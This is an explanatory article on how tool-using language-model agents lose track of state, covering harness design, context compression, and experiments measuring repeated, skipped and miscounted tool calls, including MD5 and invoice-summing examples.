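# State-tracking failures in tool-using language-model agents: repeated, skipped and miscounted operations

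## The tool-use loop and the state it must carry

A language-model agent is a language model that acts by issuing tool calls and reading the results over many turns. A tool call is a structured request, containing a tool's name and arguments, that an ordinary program executes, for example to look up an invoice, run a shell command or send an email. Much of the work people give agents consists of doing one small thing for every item on a list. Even if each step is easy, the agent can get the job wrong by handling an item twice, skipping one or losing count. These errors are state-tracking failures. The state is the information the agent needs to choose the next call correctly, and often the only record of it is the growing text of the agent's run.

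Coding agents, which read files, write and run code, and issue commands, first appeared around 2023 and came into widespread use in early 2025, according to *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026).

### How an agent runs

The language model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, does everything else, including building the model's prompts, executing its tool calls and deciding when the run ends. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, the harness determines what goes into the model's prompt and how the state of the work persists from one step to the next.

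Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the tool-use loop, the cycle of call, result and next call. The harness sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools. The model responds with one or more tool calls. The harness runs them and sends a new request containing the original messages, the model's response and the results. Each result is called an observation. The loop repeats until the model responds without a tool call, and that response is normally the final answer.

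The harness has to send everything again because the model retains nothing between requests. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a language model as a memory-less function, f(p) → a, from a prompt p to an answer a. Its parameters don't change between requests and it has no variables that outlive a request, so the new prompt has to include anything the previous step established. Anthropic's commercial interface is also stateless, and developers always send the full history, according to the company's *API usage primer for Claude*. OpenAI's interface lets developers refer back to an earlier response, but the company's coding agent Codex CLI did not use this option as of January 2026, as Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

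The transcript is the text that the harness keeps and resends. Bolin shows that a single call in Codex adds three items to it, in this order: the model's reasoning, which is text it writes for itself before it acts; the call, with its arguments and an identifying label; and the observation, which carries the same label as the call. Earlier text doesn't change, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one.

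Each request is therefore longer than the last. If the first prompt has p tokens (the word fragments a model processes) and each turn adds c more, the request at turn t has p + (t − 1)c tokens, and n requests together have np + cn(n − 1)/2. Bolin concedes that the volume of text sent grows with the square of the conversation's length. Caching, which reuses the computation for the unchanged prefix, makes the cost of running the model grow only linearly, but it doesn't give the model a variable to store anything in. The simplest harnesses do nothing further. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes one such harness, Mini-SWE-Agent, whose message list grows without bound and which relies entirely on the model's context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once.

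### A for-loop and an agent on the same job

Suppose a user wants the total and the mean of eight invoices, A to H, worth 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. A tool named get_amount returns the amount of one invoice per call. In ordinary code the job takes a few lines:

```
total = 0
for i in range(8):
    total = total + get_amount(invoices[i])
mean = total / 8
```

The variable `i` holds the position in the list, and `total` holds the sum so far. The computer overwrites both on every pass. After the fourth pass, `total` is 100, and no later step needs the first four amounts.

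The table below shows a correct run by an agent that makes one call per turn. The first three columns describe what the harness appends to the transcript. The other three give the state after each turn, which the transcript does not contain unless someone writes it there.

| Turn | Call | Observation | Finished | Next | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | get_amount(A) | 10 | A | B | 10 |
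| 2 | get_amount(B) | 20 | A, B | C | 30 |
| 3 | get_amount(C) | 30 | A to C | D | 60 |
| 4 | get_amount(D) | 40 | A to D | E | 100 |
| 5 | get_amount(E) | 50 | A to E | F | 150 |
| 6 | get_amount(F) | 60 | A to F | G | 210 |
| 7 | get_amount(G) | 70 | A to G | H | 280 |
| 8 | get_amount(H) | 80 | A to H | none | 360 |

The ninth request contains the question, eight calls and eight observations, and the model outputs a total of 360 and a mean of 45. It has processed the observation for A eight times, once in every request after the first.

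Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, set up the same contrast on a much larger scale. Their agent computes MD5, a function that turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint, by calling a tool for each elementary operation. In pseudocode, the procedure is a for-loop of 64 rounds that updates four 32-bit numbers, a, b, c and d. The agent carries it out in 196 calls: two to set up, three in each round and two to finish. At the end of each round the four numbers change places, which takes one assignment in code. The agent, which runs on the open model gpt-oss-120b, has to copy numbers of up to ten digits from its transcript into the right arguments of the next call. New errors occurred most often during this copying.

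### The three parts of the state

In the for-loop, the order is fixed, so i = 4 means both that E comes next and that A to D are done. An agent may work out of order, so it helps to separate the set of finished items, the position in the sequence, and the counter or running total. The transcript contains different evidence for each.

The agent can infer the finished set from the arguments of earlier calls whose observations show success. A call for D that returned an error leaves D unfinished. *CarryOn* (2026), a study of what agents should keep in context, includes a strict rule for this in its instructions for labelling the state of past runs. Items stay on the processed list unless later evidence invalidates them, and they leave the remaining list only on evidence that they are processed or out of scope.

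When the order is fixed and every item has a name, the position is the first item on the list that is not in the finished set. When the order is free, any unfinished item can come next. A sequence of identical operations, such as pressing the same button eight times, is the hard case, because no call differs from any other and the position is just the number of earlier calls. MD5 falls between these cases, because the round number appears as an argument in two of the three calls in a round, but no line gives the number of the next round.

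A count of finished invoices needs only the calls. The total also needs the observations, each of them once.

These parts can fail separately in practice. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave the small open model Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched off, a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record the model had to write a counter, copy a code and add two integers, or flag the record as a duplicate if its code had come up before. Over 20 runs the counter was right in all 8,000 steps, while errors in recognising duplicates became more frequent in the second half. The model kept the count but partly lost track of which records it had already processed. The task involves no tool calls, and a counter that goes up by one is about the easiest state to track, so the result does not show that counting is reliable in general.

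### What the harness may remove

When the transcript nears the limit of the context window, many harnesses use context compression, which replaces older parts with a summary. Codex does this once the token count passes a threshold. Anthropic's kit for building agents does it too, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive. In a job like the invoice one, the list of items to process is usually in the first message. After compression, all three parts of the state depend on what the summary kept.

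A milder method removes only old observations. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes an option in the company's interface that replaces the oldest tool results with a placeholder once the transcript exceeds a set length. By default, it leaves the calls in place. Suppose a run is long enough to trigger this clearing and the harness keeps the three newest results. After invoice H, the transcript would still list all eight calls, so the finished set and the count would be intact. But only the amounts 60, 70 and 80 would remain, so the agent could not recover the total unless it had written it down or made the calls again.

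Reasoning is one place where a model might have written down the running total. If the model notes a total of 100 in its reasoning after D, it can see that figure at the next turn only if the harness sends the reasoning back, as Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains for Claude. By default, Anthropic keeps all earlier reasoning for Claude Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, and all Fable and Mythos models. For older Opus and Sonnet models, and for Haiku models up to 4.5, it keeps only the reasoning from the last assistant turn, which can include several tool calls. Reasoning can also be lost when the model is changed during a run. Claude Opus 5.5 cannot read the reasoning of Claude Fable 5.1, and the interface drops it from the request without raising an error.

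### Written-out and reconstructed state

A harness can write the state into the transcript at every step so that the model doesn't have to reconstruct it. The observation for the fourth invoice might then read "amount 40, four of eight done, total 100, next E". Without this line, the same information is still in the transcript, but it is spread across four calls and four amounts.

Anand, Wang and Du (2026), in *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?*, built a test around this difference. An agent has to complete eight operations on a few registers, each holding a number from 0 to 7. It receives the starting values once. Each successful operation adds a known amount to one register, modulo 8, and the correct choice in an operation depends on the current value of some register. Under "snapshot" feedback, each observation repeats all the current values. Under "history" feedback, it gives only the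 completed operations and the latest update. An agent that tracks the values exactly can complete the task under either condition, since history feedback "removes convenient refreshes, not recoverable information". This evidence doesn't establish how much losing the refreshes affects language models, because nearly all of the runs used short hand-written programs instead of a model. A language model with 0.5 billion parameters completed none of its 256 tasks, and a GPT model accessed through Copilot completed 8 of 16, which is too small a sample to support a conclusion.

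Evidence from phone-operating agents, which work from screenshots, is more direct. In *Benchmarking General Mobile Assistants in Challenging Real-World Scenarios* (2026), adding explicit state tracking generally raised scores. On the first three tiers of difficulty, the gain tended to shrink as the harness retained more old screenshots, as one would expect if a fuller history can substitute for explicit tracking. On the most complex workflows, explicit tracking could still help even with a fuller history, so information in the transcript is evidently not always ready for the agent to use. According to *LedgerAgent* (2026), customer-service agents may retrieve the right records and still act on stale, missing or wrongly reconstructed information when the state is kept only in the transcript.

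The model can also write the state out itself. Serval uses the term carried state for a value that the model must rewrite at every step from its own previous output, as with the counter in the ledger. *CarryOn* includes a tool argument where the model must state what is done, what is open and what comes next, and the harness strips this line out before it executes the call. With carried state, the model can add one to the last line instead of counting through the whole transcript, but if the last line is wrong, the next value will be wrong too. A snapshot that the harness computes in code does not have that weakness.

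### Repeat, skip and miscount

Two numbers per operation are enough to define the errors in an agent's calls. Let r(x) be the number of times the task requires operation x, and d(x) the number of times the agent has successfully carried it out. An evaluator can count d(x) from the trace, the logged sequence of calls and observations. In the invoice job, r(x) = 1 for each of the eight lookups, and in the correct run, d(x) = 1 for each as well.

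The agent has repeated x if d(x) > r(x), and has skipped it if d(x) < r(x) at the end of the run, whether it passed over the item or stopped too early to reach it. A repeat occurs as soon as the agent makes the surplus call, but a skip is definite only at the end of the run, because until then the agent can still go back for the missing item.

The required number r(x) can differ from 1 and can change during the task. If a lookup fails, d(x) stays at 0, so the second attempt is not a repeat. If the user asks for a fresh reading, r(x) rises to 2. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) applies the same idea in a record that marks each project step as done, to do, blocked or cancelled, where redoing a finished step requires authorization.

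The comparison has to be made operation by operation. A run that looks up C twice and never looks up F makes eight calls, the same number as the correct run, but contains one repeat and one skip. Pai and Xian report a run that finished after 172 calls instead of 196. Something is missing, but we can't tell what from the total. Counting turns doesn't solve this, because one response can contain several calls. In Anthropic's worked example, the model reads two files in a single turn, and the coding agent OpenHands, as *Harness Engineering* describes it, executes all the calls in a response as one batch.

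A miscount is an error in a value rather than in a call. The value can be a counter, a total or a reported number of items. For the finished invoice job, any count other than 8 or any total other than 360 is a miscount. A repeat can cause a miscount by adding an amount twice, and a skip can cause one by leaving an amount out. A miscount can also occur when d(x) = r(x) for every invoice and the trace has no errors.

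Other failures can produce an equally bad answer without any loss of state. The agent may call the wrong tool, such as one that sends payment reminders instead of get_amount, or supply a wrong argument, such as invoice K, which is not on the list. Neither call raises d(x) for a required lookup, and a skip results only if the agent never makes the proper call. A wrong argument can also be a state-tracking failure when the argument is itself a piece of state. In the MD5 runs, for example, the agent sometimes passed a tool a number that it had carried over wrongly. Pai and Xian compare the inputs of every call with the correct trace and look for the first divergence, to separate the original error from the errors that follow from it.

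In an arithmetic error, the model starts a step with the right inputs but calculates the wrong result. If the total is 100 and invoice E returns 50, writing 140 is an arithmetic error, whereas writing 110 because invoice D's 40 was dropped from the sum is a state-tracking failure. Both produce a wrong total, so an evaluator needs to see the individual step to tell which occurred. Pai and Xian separated the two by having a second model, the worker, do the arithmetic. Immediately correcting all the worker's results was not enough to fix a run in which the first model had carried a number over wrongly.

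Operations can also repeat because the harness code has no reliable exit, whatever the quality of the model's bookkeeping. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 6,549 repositories of agent software for "infinite agentic loops", which are paths in a program that can trigger model or tool calls repeatedly with no effective limit. They confirmed 68 cases in 47 projects. In their main example, the program queries the model again for as long as the model keeps requesting web searches, appends each request and its result to the message history, and sets neither a maximum number of calls nor a timeout. An analyst can find such a fault in the source code before any model runs. Hou and colleagues exclude cases in which an agent makes no progress but the code gives no sign of it, and these include repeats caused by the model. For example, a model may keep looking up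 invoice C until it reaches the harness's limit on turns, even if that limit is sound. The run then ends with every remaining invoice skipped.

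## Why agents repeat calls they have already made

An agent that looks up invoice C twice may have no record of the first lookup. The harness may have dropped it when compressing the transcript, or the result may never have arrived, as when a payment service executes a request but its reply times out. The record may also be in the transcript, and the model repeats the call anyway. The harness can fix a missing record by keeping it, but a better record does little for a model that doesn't use the one it has. Experiments from 2026 provide evidence for both explanations.

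### An exact definition

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, define a repeat as a tool call that the agent has made before, with the same arguments, and that returns the same observation as before. Let a_t be the call at step t and o_t its observation. A function κ puts each call into a standard form, so that differences in spacing or in the order of arguments don't matter. Then:

```
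x_t = (κ(a_t), o_t)
s_t = 1  if x_t = x_i for some i < t
s_t = 0  otherwise
```

A step counts as a repeat (s_t = 1) only if its observation matches an earlier one byte for byte. In one example, an agent has to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It calls a search tool three times from the same starting cell and gets the coordinates (3, 0) each time, because it has not yet marked that server as visited. The second and third calls are repeats.

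A program can apply this rule to any trace without knowing what the task requires. But its results can differ from a comparison of completed operations, d(x), with required ones, r(x). If a lookup fails twice with the same error, the second attempt counts as a repeat under the new rule, although d(x) is still 0. If an agent sends a customer the same reminder twice and gets a new message number each time, the second reminder doesn't count as a repeat. Looser definitions also count some useful work as repetition. With the full transcript, calls that nearly duplicated an earlier one were more common in the tasks the agent solved.

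### What compression does to the repeat rate

Chen and colleagues ran the open model Qwen3-8B on 300 tasks from CodeGym, a collection of coding problems that the agent solves through many small tool calls. With the full transcript, 29.0% of the runs contained at least one repeated call. In a second condition, the harness compressed the transcript whenever it passed 4,096 tokens. It kept the instructions, the task and the six newest messages, and replaced everything in between with a summary written by the same model. The share of runs with a repeated call rose to 57.3%, and to 64.7% when the limit was 2,048 tokens.

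The table gives the share of runs with a repeat for all the models that Chen and colleagues tested both ways.

| Model | Full transcript | With compression |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 46.5% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 61.9% |

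The Gemini rows cover only the tasks on which compression occurred. Compression occurs only in longer runs, which contain more repeats anyway, so comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro's compressed runs with all of its full-transcript runs overstates the increase in repeats. That comparison gives a 2.9-fold increase, while comparing runs on the same 139 tasks gives a 1.9-fold increase. The harness compressed Gemini's transcripts at only 1,400 tokens because the runs were short, so the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial harnesses with much higher limits. For Llama-3.1-8B, compression made no difference.

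Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, controlled more tightly for task difficulty. They used the large model MiniMax-M3 on AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web applications that the agent operates through tool calls. At 590 points where the harness compressed the transcript, they restored the applications to the same state and let the agent continue for up to five calls, with either the newest stretch of the transcript in full or the new summary in its place. Over 4,640 continuations, the summary led to more calls that the applications blocked or answered with an error. At the first call, the increase was 0.108 per continuation. Exact repeats of earlier calls increased by only 0.031 at the first call, but by more at the second. Min and colleagues suggest that the agent first acts without a clear view of the current state and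 then makes extra calls to recover it.

Some of these extra calls are sensible, since they recover a value that the summary left out. Chen and colleagues still count them as repeats because their rule compares each call with the whole run, including the parts the model can no longer read. Compression also doesn't stop repeats that would have happened anyway. According to *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026), a study of coding agents, a repeated file read uses fewer resources when the transcript is compressed, but compression does not prevent it.

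### Removing the record of a call

Chen and colleagues tested whether a missing record causes repeats by editing the text that the model reads. They selected 300 post-compression decision points from 253 CodeGym tasks before running the model on any of them. For each point, they prepared one version of the text with the latest completed call and its observation and one without, then sampled Qwen3-8B's next call eight times from each version. The model repeated that completed call in 3.3% of samples when the record was present and in 48.8% when it was missing. Only the record differed between versions, so its absence caused the extra repeats.

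The wording of the record had little effect on how often the model repeated a call. At 150 other points where the agent had repeated a call during training runs, the model repeated it in 15.3% of samples with the original record, 17.6% with a one-line statement of the call and its result, and 16.5% with the same statement inside the summary, compared with 43.3% with no record. All versions had the same length, so text length does not explain the effect.

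The model also distinguished a call it had made from one it had only planned. In a further test, a note that the agent had proposed a call but not run it left the chance of making that call at 73.9%, almost the same as before the call had run. The chance was 4.9% right after the call had run and 16.5% at the later point where the agent had actually repeated it, with the record still present. Chen and colleagues infer that the record's influence fades as the transcript grows. However, they chose these later points because a repeat had occurred there, so selection may explain part of the difference.

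Missing records explain only some of the repeated calls. In 25.2% of the compressed runs, Qwen3-8B repeated a call even though the call and its observation were still in its context word for word. In another 32.1%, every call it repeated had been summarized. The 25.2% is close to the 29.0% for agents with the full transcript, so missing records account for roughly the additional repetition under compression.

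Even a small chance of repeating a call at each step can produce a repeat in many runs. If the chance were a constant 3.3% over twelve calls, about the length of an average full-transcript run, 33% of runs (1 − 0.967^12) would contain a repeat. In practice the chance is not constant, and with the full transcript, repeats rose from 2.3% of the first five steps to 13.9% of steps sixteen to twenty. Serval's ledger test showed a similar late decline in recognising duplicates.

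### Why ledgers and blockers helped little

Listing past calls in the summary has not consistently reduced repeats. Chen and colleagues tried several formats with Qwen3-8B. With the ordinary summary, 57.3% of runs contained a repeat. The share fell to 52.0% with a trace of executed calls and 54.0% with added warnings about past calls, but rose to 62.7% with a ledger of actions the agent had tried. On Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the share was 47.1% with an ordinary summary and 64.4% with a structured trace.

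Chen and colleagues conclude that the agent often fails to use a record it has. The full-transcript runs support this, because no ledger can be more complete than the transcript and those agents still repeated calls in 29.0% of runs. But this doesn't explain why the repeat rate with ledgers stayed above 50%, when a perfect ledger should have brought it down to about 29%. A ledger could name a call but omit the value the agent needs now, or the summary around it could misstate how much of the work is done. The experiments don't separate these possibilities. Min and colleagues also leave open whether the harm from compression comes from missing information, distorted progress or poor use of what the summary retains.

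Better summaries can still help. Min and colleagues compared alternative summaries at the same point in a run by counting the blocked and repeated calls that followed each one. They then had a model revise the summary-writing instructions based on which summaries did better. On AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 solved 77.1% of tasks with the revised instructions, 71.4% with the best existing method, and 85.7% without compression.

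A duplicate blocker acts after the model issues a call it has already made. The harness returns the earlier result with a warning instead of executing the call again. With the blocker, only 5.7% of Qwen3-8B's runs contained a repeat that the harness executed, but the model still proposed an already executed call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without it. The average run went from 15.00 steps to 14.71, and task success went from 25.1% to 25.3%. The blocker didn't save any computation either, because the model had to generate every blocked call in full and then read the reply. Preventing a second execution would be well worth it for a call that sends money, but on CodeGym a repeated call mostly wastes a turn, and the blocker doesn't prevent that.

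### Training on the agent's own repeats

Chen and colleagues then trained the model with a method, also called DeLoop, that takes its examples from the agent's own runs. Whenever the agent repeats a call, that call becomes the rejected action, y⁻. The preferred action, y⁺, is the first later step in the same run that is neither a repeat nor the same call. Both actions are paired with the same text x, the model's input just before the repeat. In the server example, the repeated search is y⁻ and the later call that marks the server as visited is y⁺. If the run ends before such a step, the repeat yields no pair.

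Finding the pairs does not require correct answers, rewards or a second model as a judge. For Qwen3-8B, 82.6% of the 8,000 pairs came from failed runs.

The training uses direct preference optimization, a standard method for making a model favour one response over another. The loss for one pair is

```
L = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) )
                − log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ] )
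```

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to action y after text x, and π_ref is the probability that the original model, which stays fixed, assigns to the same action. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.05, scales the comparison. The loss falls as the preferred action gains probability relative to the rejected one, compared with the original model.

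After training, the share of Qwen3-8B's compressed runs that contained a repeat fell from 57.3% to 6.1%. Task success rose only slightly, from 25.1% to 25.9%, and the average run shortened from 15.00 steps to 4.67.

Some of the improvement comes from shorter runs, which have fewer opportunities for a repeat. At 250 points where the original agent had repeated a call, the trained model submitted a final answer 24.0% of the time, against 3.6% before training. A more aggressive version of the training cut the share of runs containing a repeat to 0.7%, but it also cut the average run to 1.60 steps and success to 19.3%. But the first trained model also repeated calls less often at the same point in a run, with repeats falling from 22.3% to 4.1% of calls in steps six to ten.

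Training mostly taught the model to avoid the repeated call. In the training logs, the average log-probability of that call fell from −40.6 to −132.6, while that of the preferred action also fell slightly, from −44.0 to −51.1. Training the model only to imitate the preferred actions left repeats in 37.7% of runs. The choice of pairs also mattered. In a separate test on 128 tasks, training on about 1,000 pairs built from repeats reduced the repeat rate to 9.4%, but a similar amount of training on random pairs of actions from the agent's runs left it at 69.5%.

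### The pull to copy

None of this explains why a model would repeat a call when both the call and its result are in its context. One possible cause is that language models tend to copy earlier text. Their attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier text to the current position, include a type called induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the text the model has just produced and raises the probability of whatever followed it. Once the agent has written `get_amount(`, an earlier `get_amount(C)` in the transcript makes C a more likely continuation.

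Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how much a record of a failed call adds to the probability of the same call. The experiments used six small models in a simulated office with twelve tools, such as a contact list and a calendar. Let C be the transcript before the failed call a, and o the error message that the call returned. The corrective gain is

```
G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C followed by a and o)
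```

If the model learns from the failure, the call becomes less probable and G is positive. The average G was negative in every model, so the failed call typically became more probable. The overall mean was −17.38 nats (units of natural logarithm), or about −1.03 per token, which corresponds to multiplying the odds of each token in the failed call by about 2.8.

Adding a failed call to the transcript gives the model both the text of the call and the information that it failed. To separate the two effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one that reported neither success nor failure. The surface-form term is the change in the failed call's log-probability when the call is added with the neutral message. The semantic term is the further change when the error message replaces the neutral one, and the two terms add up to −G. For the smallest model, SmolLM2-135M, G was −23.92,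 with 21.69 nats from the surface form and 2.23 from the meaning. Overall, the surface form accounted for 83% of the effect. The semantic term was small, and in a second set of tests, on repairing Python programs, it was slightly negative, meaning that the error messages made models slightly less likely to repeat the failed program.

These log-probabilities are easier to interpret as a choice among four possible calls: the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones. On average, the models gave the failed call 0.06 of the probability before the failure and 0.54 afterwards. Under greedy decoding, where a model always chooses the most probable next token, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, up from 0% before the failure. SmolLM2-135M did this in 43% of cases, while two of the six models never did.

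Other variations fit the copying explanation. Making the error message longer and more helpful had no clear effect, but quoting the call in the message, which put a second copy in the transcript, made the call 0.71 nats more likely. A second identical failure added 3.33 nats. Gumaan did not inspect the attention heads, so the experiments support copying as the cause but do not show that induction heads do the copying.

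### Why instructions and clean retries failed

Gumaan instructed the model in the prompt not to repeat a call that had already failed. The log-probability of repeating the call changed by +0.07 nats, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to +0.21. Gumaan argues that a prohibition can't easily outweigh a string already in the transcript, and cites earlier work in which forbidding something by name made models more likely to mention it. But Gumaan's instruction didn't quote the call, so the earlier work is more an analogy than a direct explanation.

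The other remedy is to delete the failed attempt and try again from a clean transcript. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) gives a simple model of why this should work. A task consists of T calls, each of which fails with probability ε₀ if the transcript is clean and with a higher probability ε₁ if it contains a failed attempt. The task therefore succeeds with probability (1 − ε₀)^T in the first case and (1 − ε₁)^T in the second. If ε₀ is 2% and ε₁ is 14%, then in this model deleting the failed attempt raises the chance of completing a ten-call task from 22% to 82%.

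Gumaan tested this by letting Qwen2.5-0.5B act freely on 24 tasks with greedy decoding. With the ordinary transcript, 31% of its failed calls were exact copies of an earlier failed call. With deletion, this rose to 80%. Deleting an attempt gives the model exactly the same text as before, and under greedy decoding the same text always produces the same call. The formula assumes that each attempt has a fresh chance of success, which requires some randomness in how the model chooses its words.

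Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong made copying less likely, lowering the call's log-probability by 13.22 nats relative to the ordinary transcript. In the free runs, 16% of failed calls were copies, but with only 24 tasks, that result could be chance. Blocking the exact token sequence during generation brought the share down to 8%, a clear difference. On at least one task, however, the model still made the same wrong call, with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument.

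### How far the copying result extends

Gumaan's six models have between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models in commercial agents. Within each model family, the larger version copied less. A line fitted through all six models reaches zero copying at about 38 billion parameters. That estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion when one model at a time is left out, and Gumaan argues against using it as a prediction.

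These are also failed calls, while most repeats in a job like the invoice example are of calls that succeeded. Gumaan constructed the failed calls by altering correct ones, to give every model the same test. Greedy decoding never produced any of them before the failure, so the models would not have made these calls themselves.

*Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026) repeated the measurement with eight small models playing Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello. On average, the record of an illegal move still made that move more likely, but the effect was clear in only four models and was reversed in Llama-3.2-1B. The direction of the effect depended on how probable the move had been beforehand. Moves that a model would not have played became more likely, and greedy decoding then produced 22% of them, whereas moves that it was about to play became less likely, though greedy decoding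 still repeated 38% of them.

This helps reconcile the copying result with the removal experiment. Chen and colleagues tested calls that the agent had reason to make, and found that the record made a repeat much less likely. An agent probably also has reason to make the calls it repeats on its own. If so, the record makes these repeats less likely but doesn't always prevent them. Nobody has yet measured the corrective gain for completed calls, so this remains an inference.

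The closest test on larger models is by Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*. They found that when a model writes a new reply, each token draws heavily on the tokens at about the same position in its earlier replies, as one would expect if the model were copying its own format and choices. They then cut the transcript back to the latest turn each time it reached twelve turns. Compared with keeping the full transcript, this raised the average score over eight environments from 54.4 to 68.9 for Qwen3-8B, from 48.3 to 59.2 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 64.6 to 71.1 for the commercial model GPT-4o-mini.

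Clearing helped here, whereas deleting failed attempts had made repeats more common in Gumaan's test. Unlike Gumaan, Wan and colleagues sampled each reply with some randomness, so the agent didn't have to write the same thing again, and they kept the latest turn. Their evidence for copying is indirect. The attention pattern goes along with poor scores, but they didn't show that it causes them, and the scores measure success in the environments, not repeats. Clearing also lowers scores when early information matters. In a simulated online shop, GPT-4o-mini scored 45.5 with the full transcript and 39.8 with clearing.

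For frontier models, the evidence so far shows only the symptom. Gumaan cites XiangqiBench, which tests these models on Chinese chess. Under one set of rules, illegal moves made up a third of all calls in failed games and about a fifteenth in successful ones. The benchmark doesn't establish why the models made them.

### Repeats and task failure

Runs with repeats fail more often. Across six Qwen3 and Gemini models with compression, Chen and colleagues found that 59.5% of runs with a repeat failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 47.6% and 11.7%. Repeats may cause failure by using up turns that the agent needs for the rest of the job, but a hard task can also produce both. An agent that gets stuck runs for longer and has more opportunities to repeat a call, and its answer may then be wrong for reasons that have little to do with the repeat.

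Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, found a similar association with GPT-4o on a simulated lockbox, a puzzle whose moving parts block one another. Conditions with more repeated action sequences had lower success rates (correlation −0.69). The agent did better when the program sometimes misreported the result of a move. With 40% of the reports reversed, its success rate was 2.85 times as high as with correct reports, and repeated sequences were least common. False reports may have helped by breaking up the repetition, but Zenkri and Brock present this only as a plausible mechanism, and the reports could also have changed the agent's choices in other ways.

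Experiments that directly reduce repeats give mixed evidence on whether repeats lower task success. For Qwen3-8B, both the duplicate blocker and DeLoop training removed most executed repeats but left task success about the same. In the larger models, DeLoop training raised success by about seven percentage points, from 45.1% to 52.3% for Qwen3-14B and from 37.7% to 44.8% for Qwen3-32B. This would fit repeats lowering success in more capable models, which may be better able to use the turns they save. But the training also changed other behavior, including when the agent stopped, so the gain may not come from having fewer repeats.

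Agents can also succeed more often without repeating fewer calls. When Chen and colleagues had the untrained Qwen3-8B sample its output more randomly, the share of runs with a repeat rose from 57.3% to 63.3%, but the share of tasks solved also rose, from 25.1% to 29.3%. In Gumaan's 24-task test, the instruction not to repeat failed calls had no clear effect on repeats but raised success from 42% to 58%. Blocking the repeated calls during generation left success at 42%.

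## Why agents skip steps and lose their place

An agent can skip a call by jumping over an item or by stopping before the end of the list. To avoid both errors, it needs to know its position in the sequence, which is often not recorded. According to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, current agents often keep intermediate decisions and evidence only in their reasoning.

The MD5 experiment by Pai and Xian, with its 196 dependent tool calls, shows in detail how an agent loses its place.

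### One round of MD5

The first call splits the padded input into sixteen 32-bit numbers, M[0] to M[15], and the second returns the starting values of a, b, c and d, the four words that the agent has to carry from round to round. The last two calls turn the final words into the digest, MD5's output. In code, round i (from 0 to 63) looks like this:

```
K, s = get_step_constants(i)
f, g = compute_f_and_g(i, b, c, d)
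new_b = mix_step(f, a, b, K, M[g], s)
a, b, c, d = d, new_b, b, c
```

The first call returns a constant K and a shift s for this round. The second combines b, c and d bit by bit into f, and returns an index g, which selects M[g], one of the sixteen message numbers. The third adds a, f, K and M[g], moves the bits of the sum s places to the left (bits that drop off the left end come back on the right), and adds b. All additions are modulo 2³².

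No tool carries out the last line, so the agent has to do it by putting each number into the right argument in the next round. In the table, A to D are the starting words and N₀ to N₃ are the results of the first four rounds.

| Before round | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | B | C | D |
| 1 | D | N₀ | B | C |
| 2 | C | N₁ | N₀ | B |
| 3 | B | N₂ | N₁ | N₀ |
| 4 | N₀ | N₃ | N₂ | N₁ |

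Each new word stays in use for four rounds, first as b, then as c, d and a. The agent copies a word into an argument five times per round, or 320 times in a full run. It also has to take M[g] from the first observation, which is more than 190 calls back by the last round. The tools accept any 32-bit number, so the agent gets no error message if it puts a word in the wrong place.

### What the runs produced

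Pai and Xian logged 105 runs of gpt-oss-120b on the provider Fireworks. Of these, 34 ended with a digest, and 21 of those digests were correct (62%). Some of the other 71 runs stopped early or kept repeating calls, but others were development runs that the researchers aborted, and they do not say how many. The success rate for a run left to finish by itself therefore lies between 20% (21 of 105) and 62%. On a second provider, Groq, only two of the same model's 73 runs produced a digest, and both digests were wrong.

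Even the lower figure shows that a model can sometimes keep its place through 196 calls. If each call had an independent 99% chance of being right, only 14% of runs would succeed.

### Finding the first error

A wrong digest doesn't show where the run went wrong, because MD5 is designed so that a small change in any round scrambles the whole result. Pai and Xian therefore wrote their own MD5 program to produce the correct trace. The first call that differs from this trace marks the original error.

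Next, Pai and Xian insert only that first error into the correct program and run it to the end. This gives the digest the agent would have produced if it had made no other errors. If it matches the agent's actual digest, the first error explains the entire failure. They report that each failed run had one original error.

The comparison matches calls by round number because agents sometimes look up the same constants twice. If it matched calls by order, a repeated lookup would shift every later call by one place, and the comparison would mark those calls as wrong. The repeats do no harm here, since the tools only calculate.

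Besides errors in moving the words, which were the most common, failed runs contained dropped and duplicated calls, and some ended too soon.

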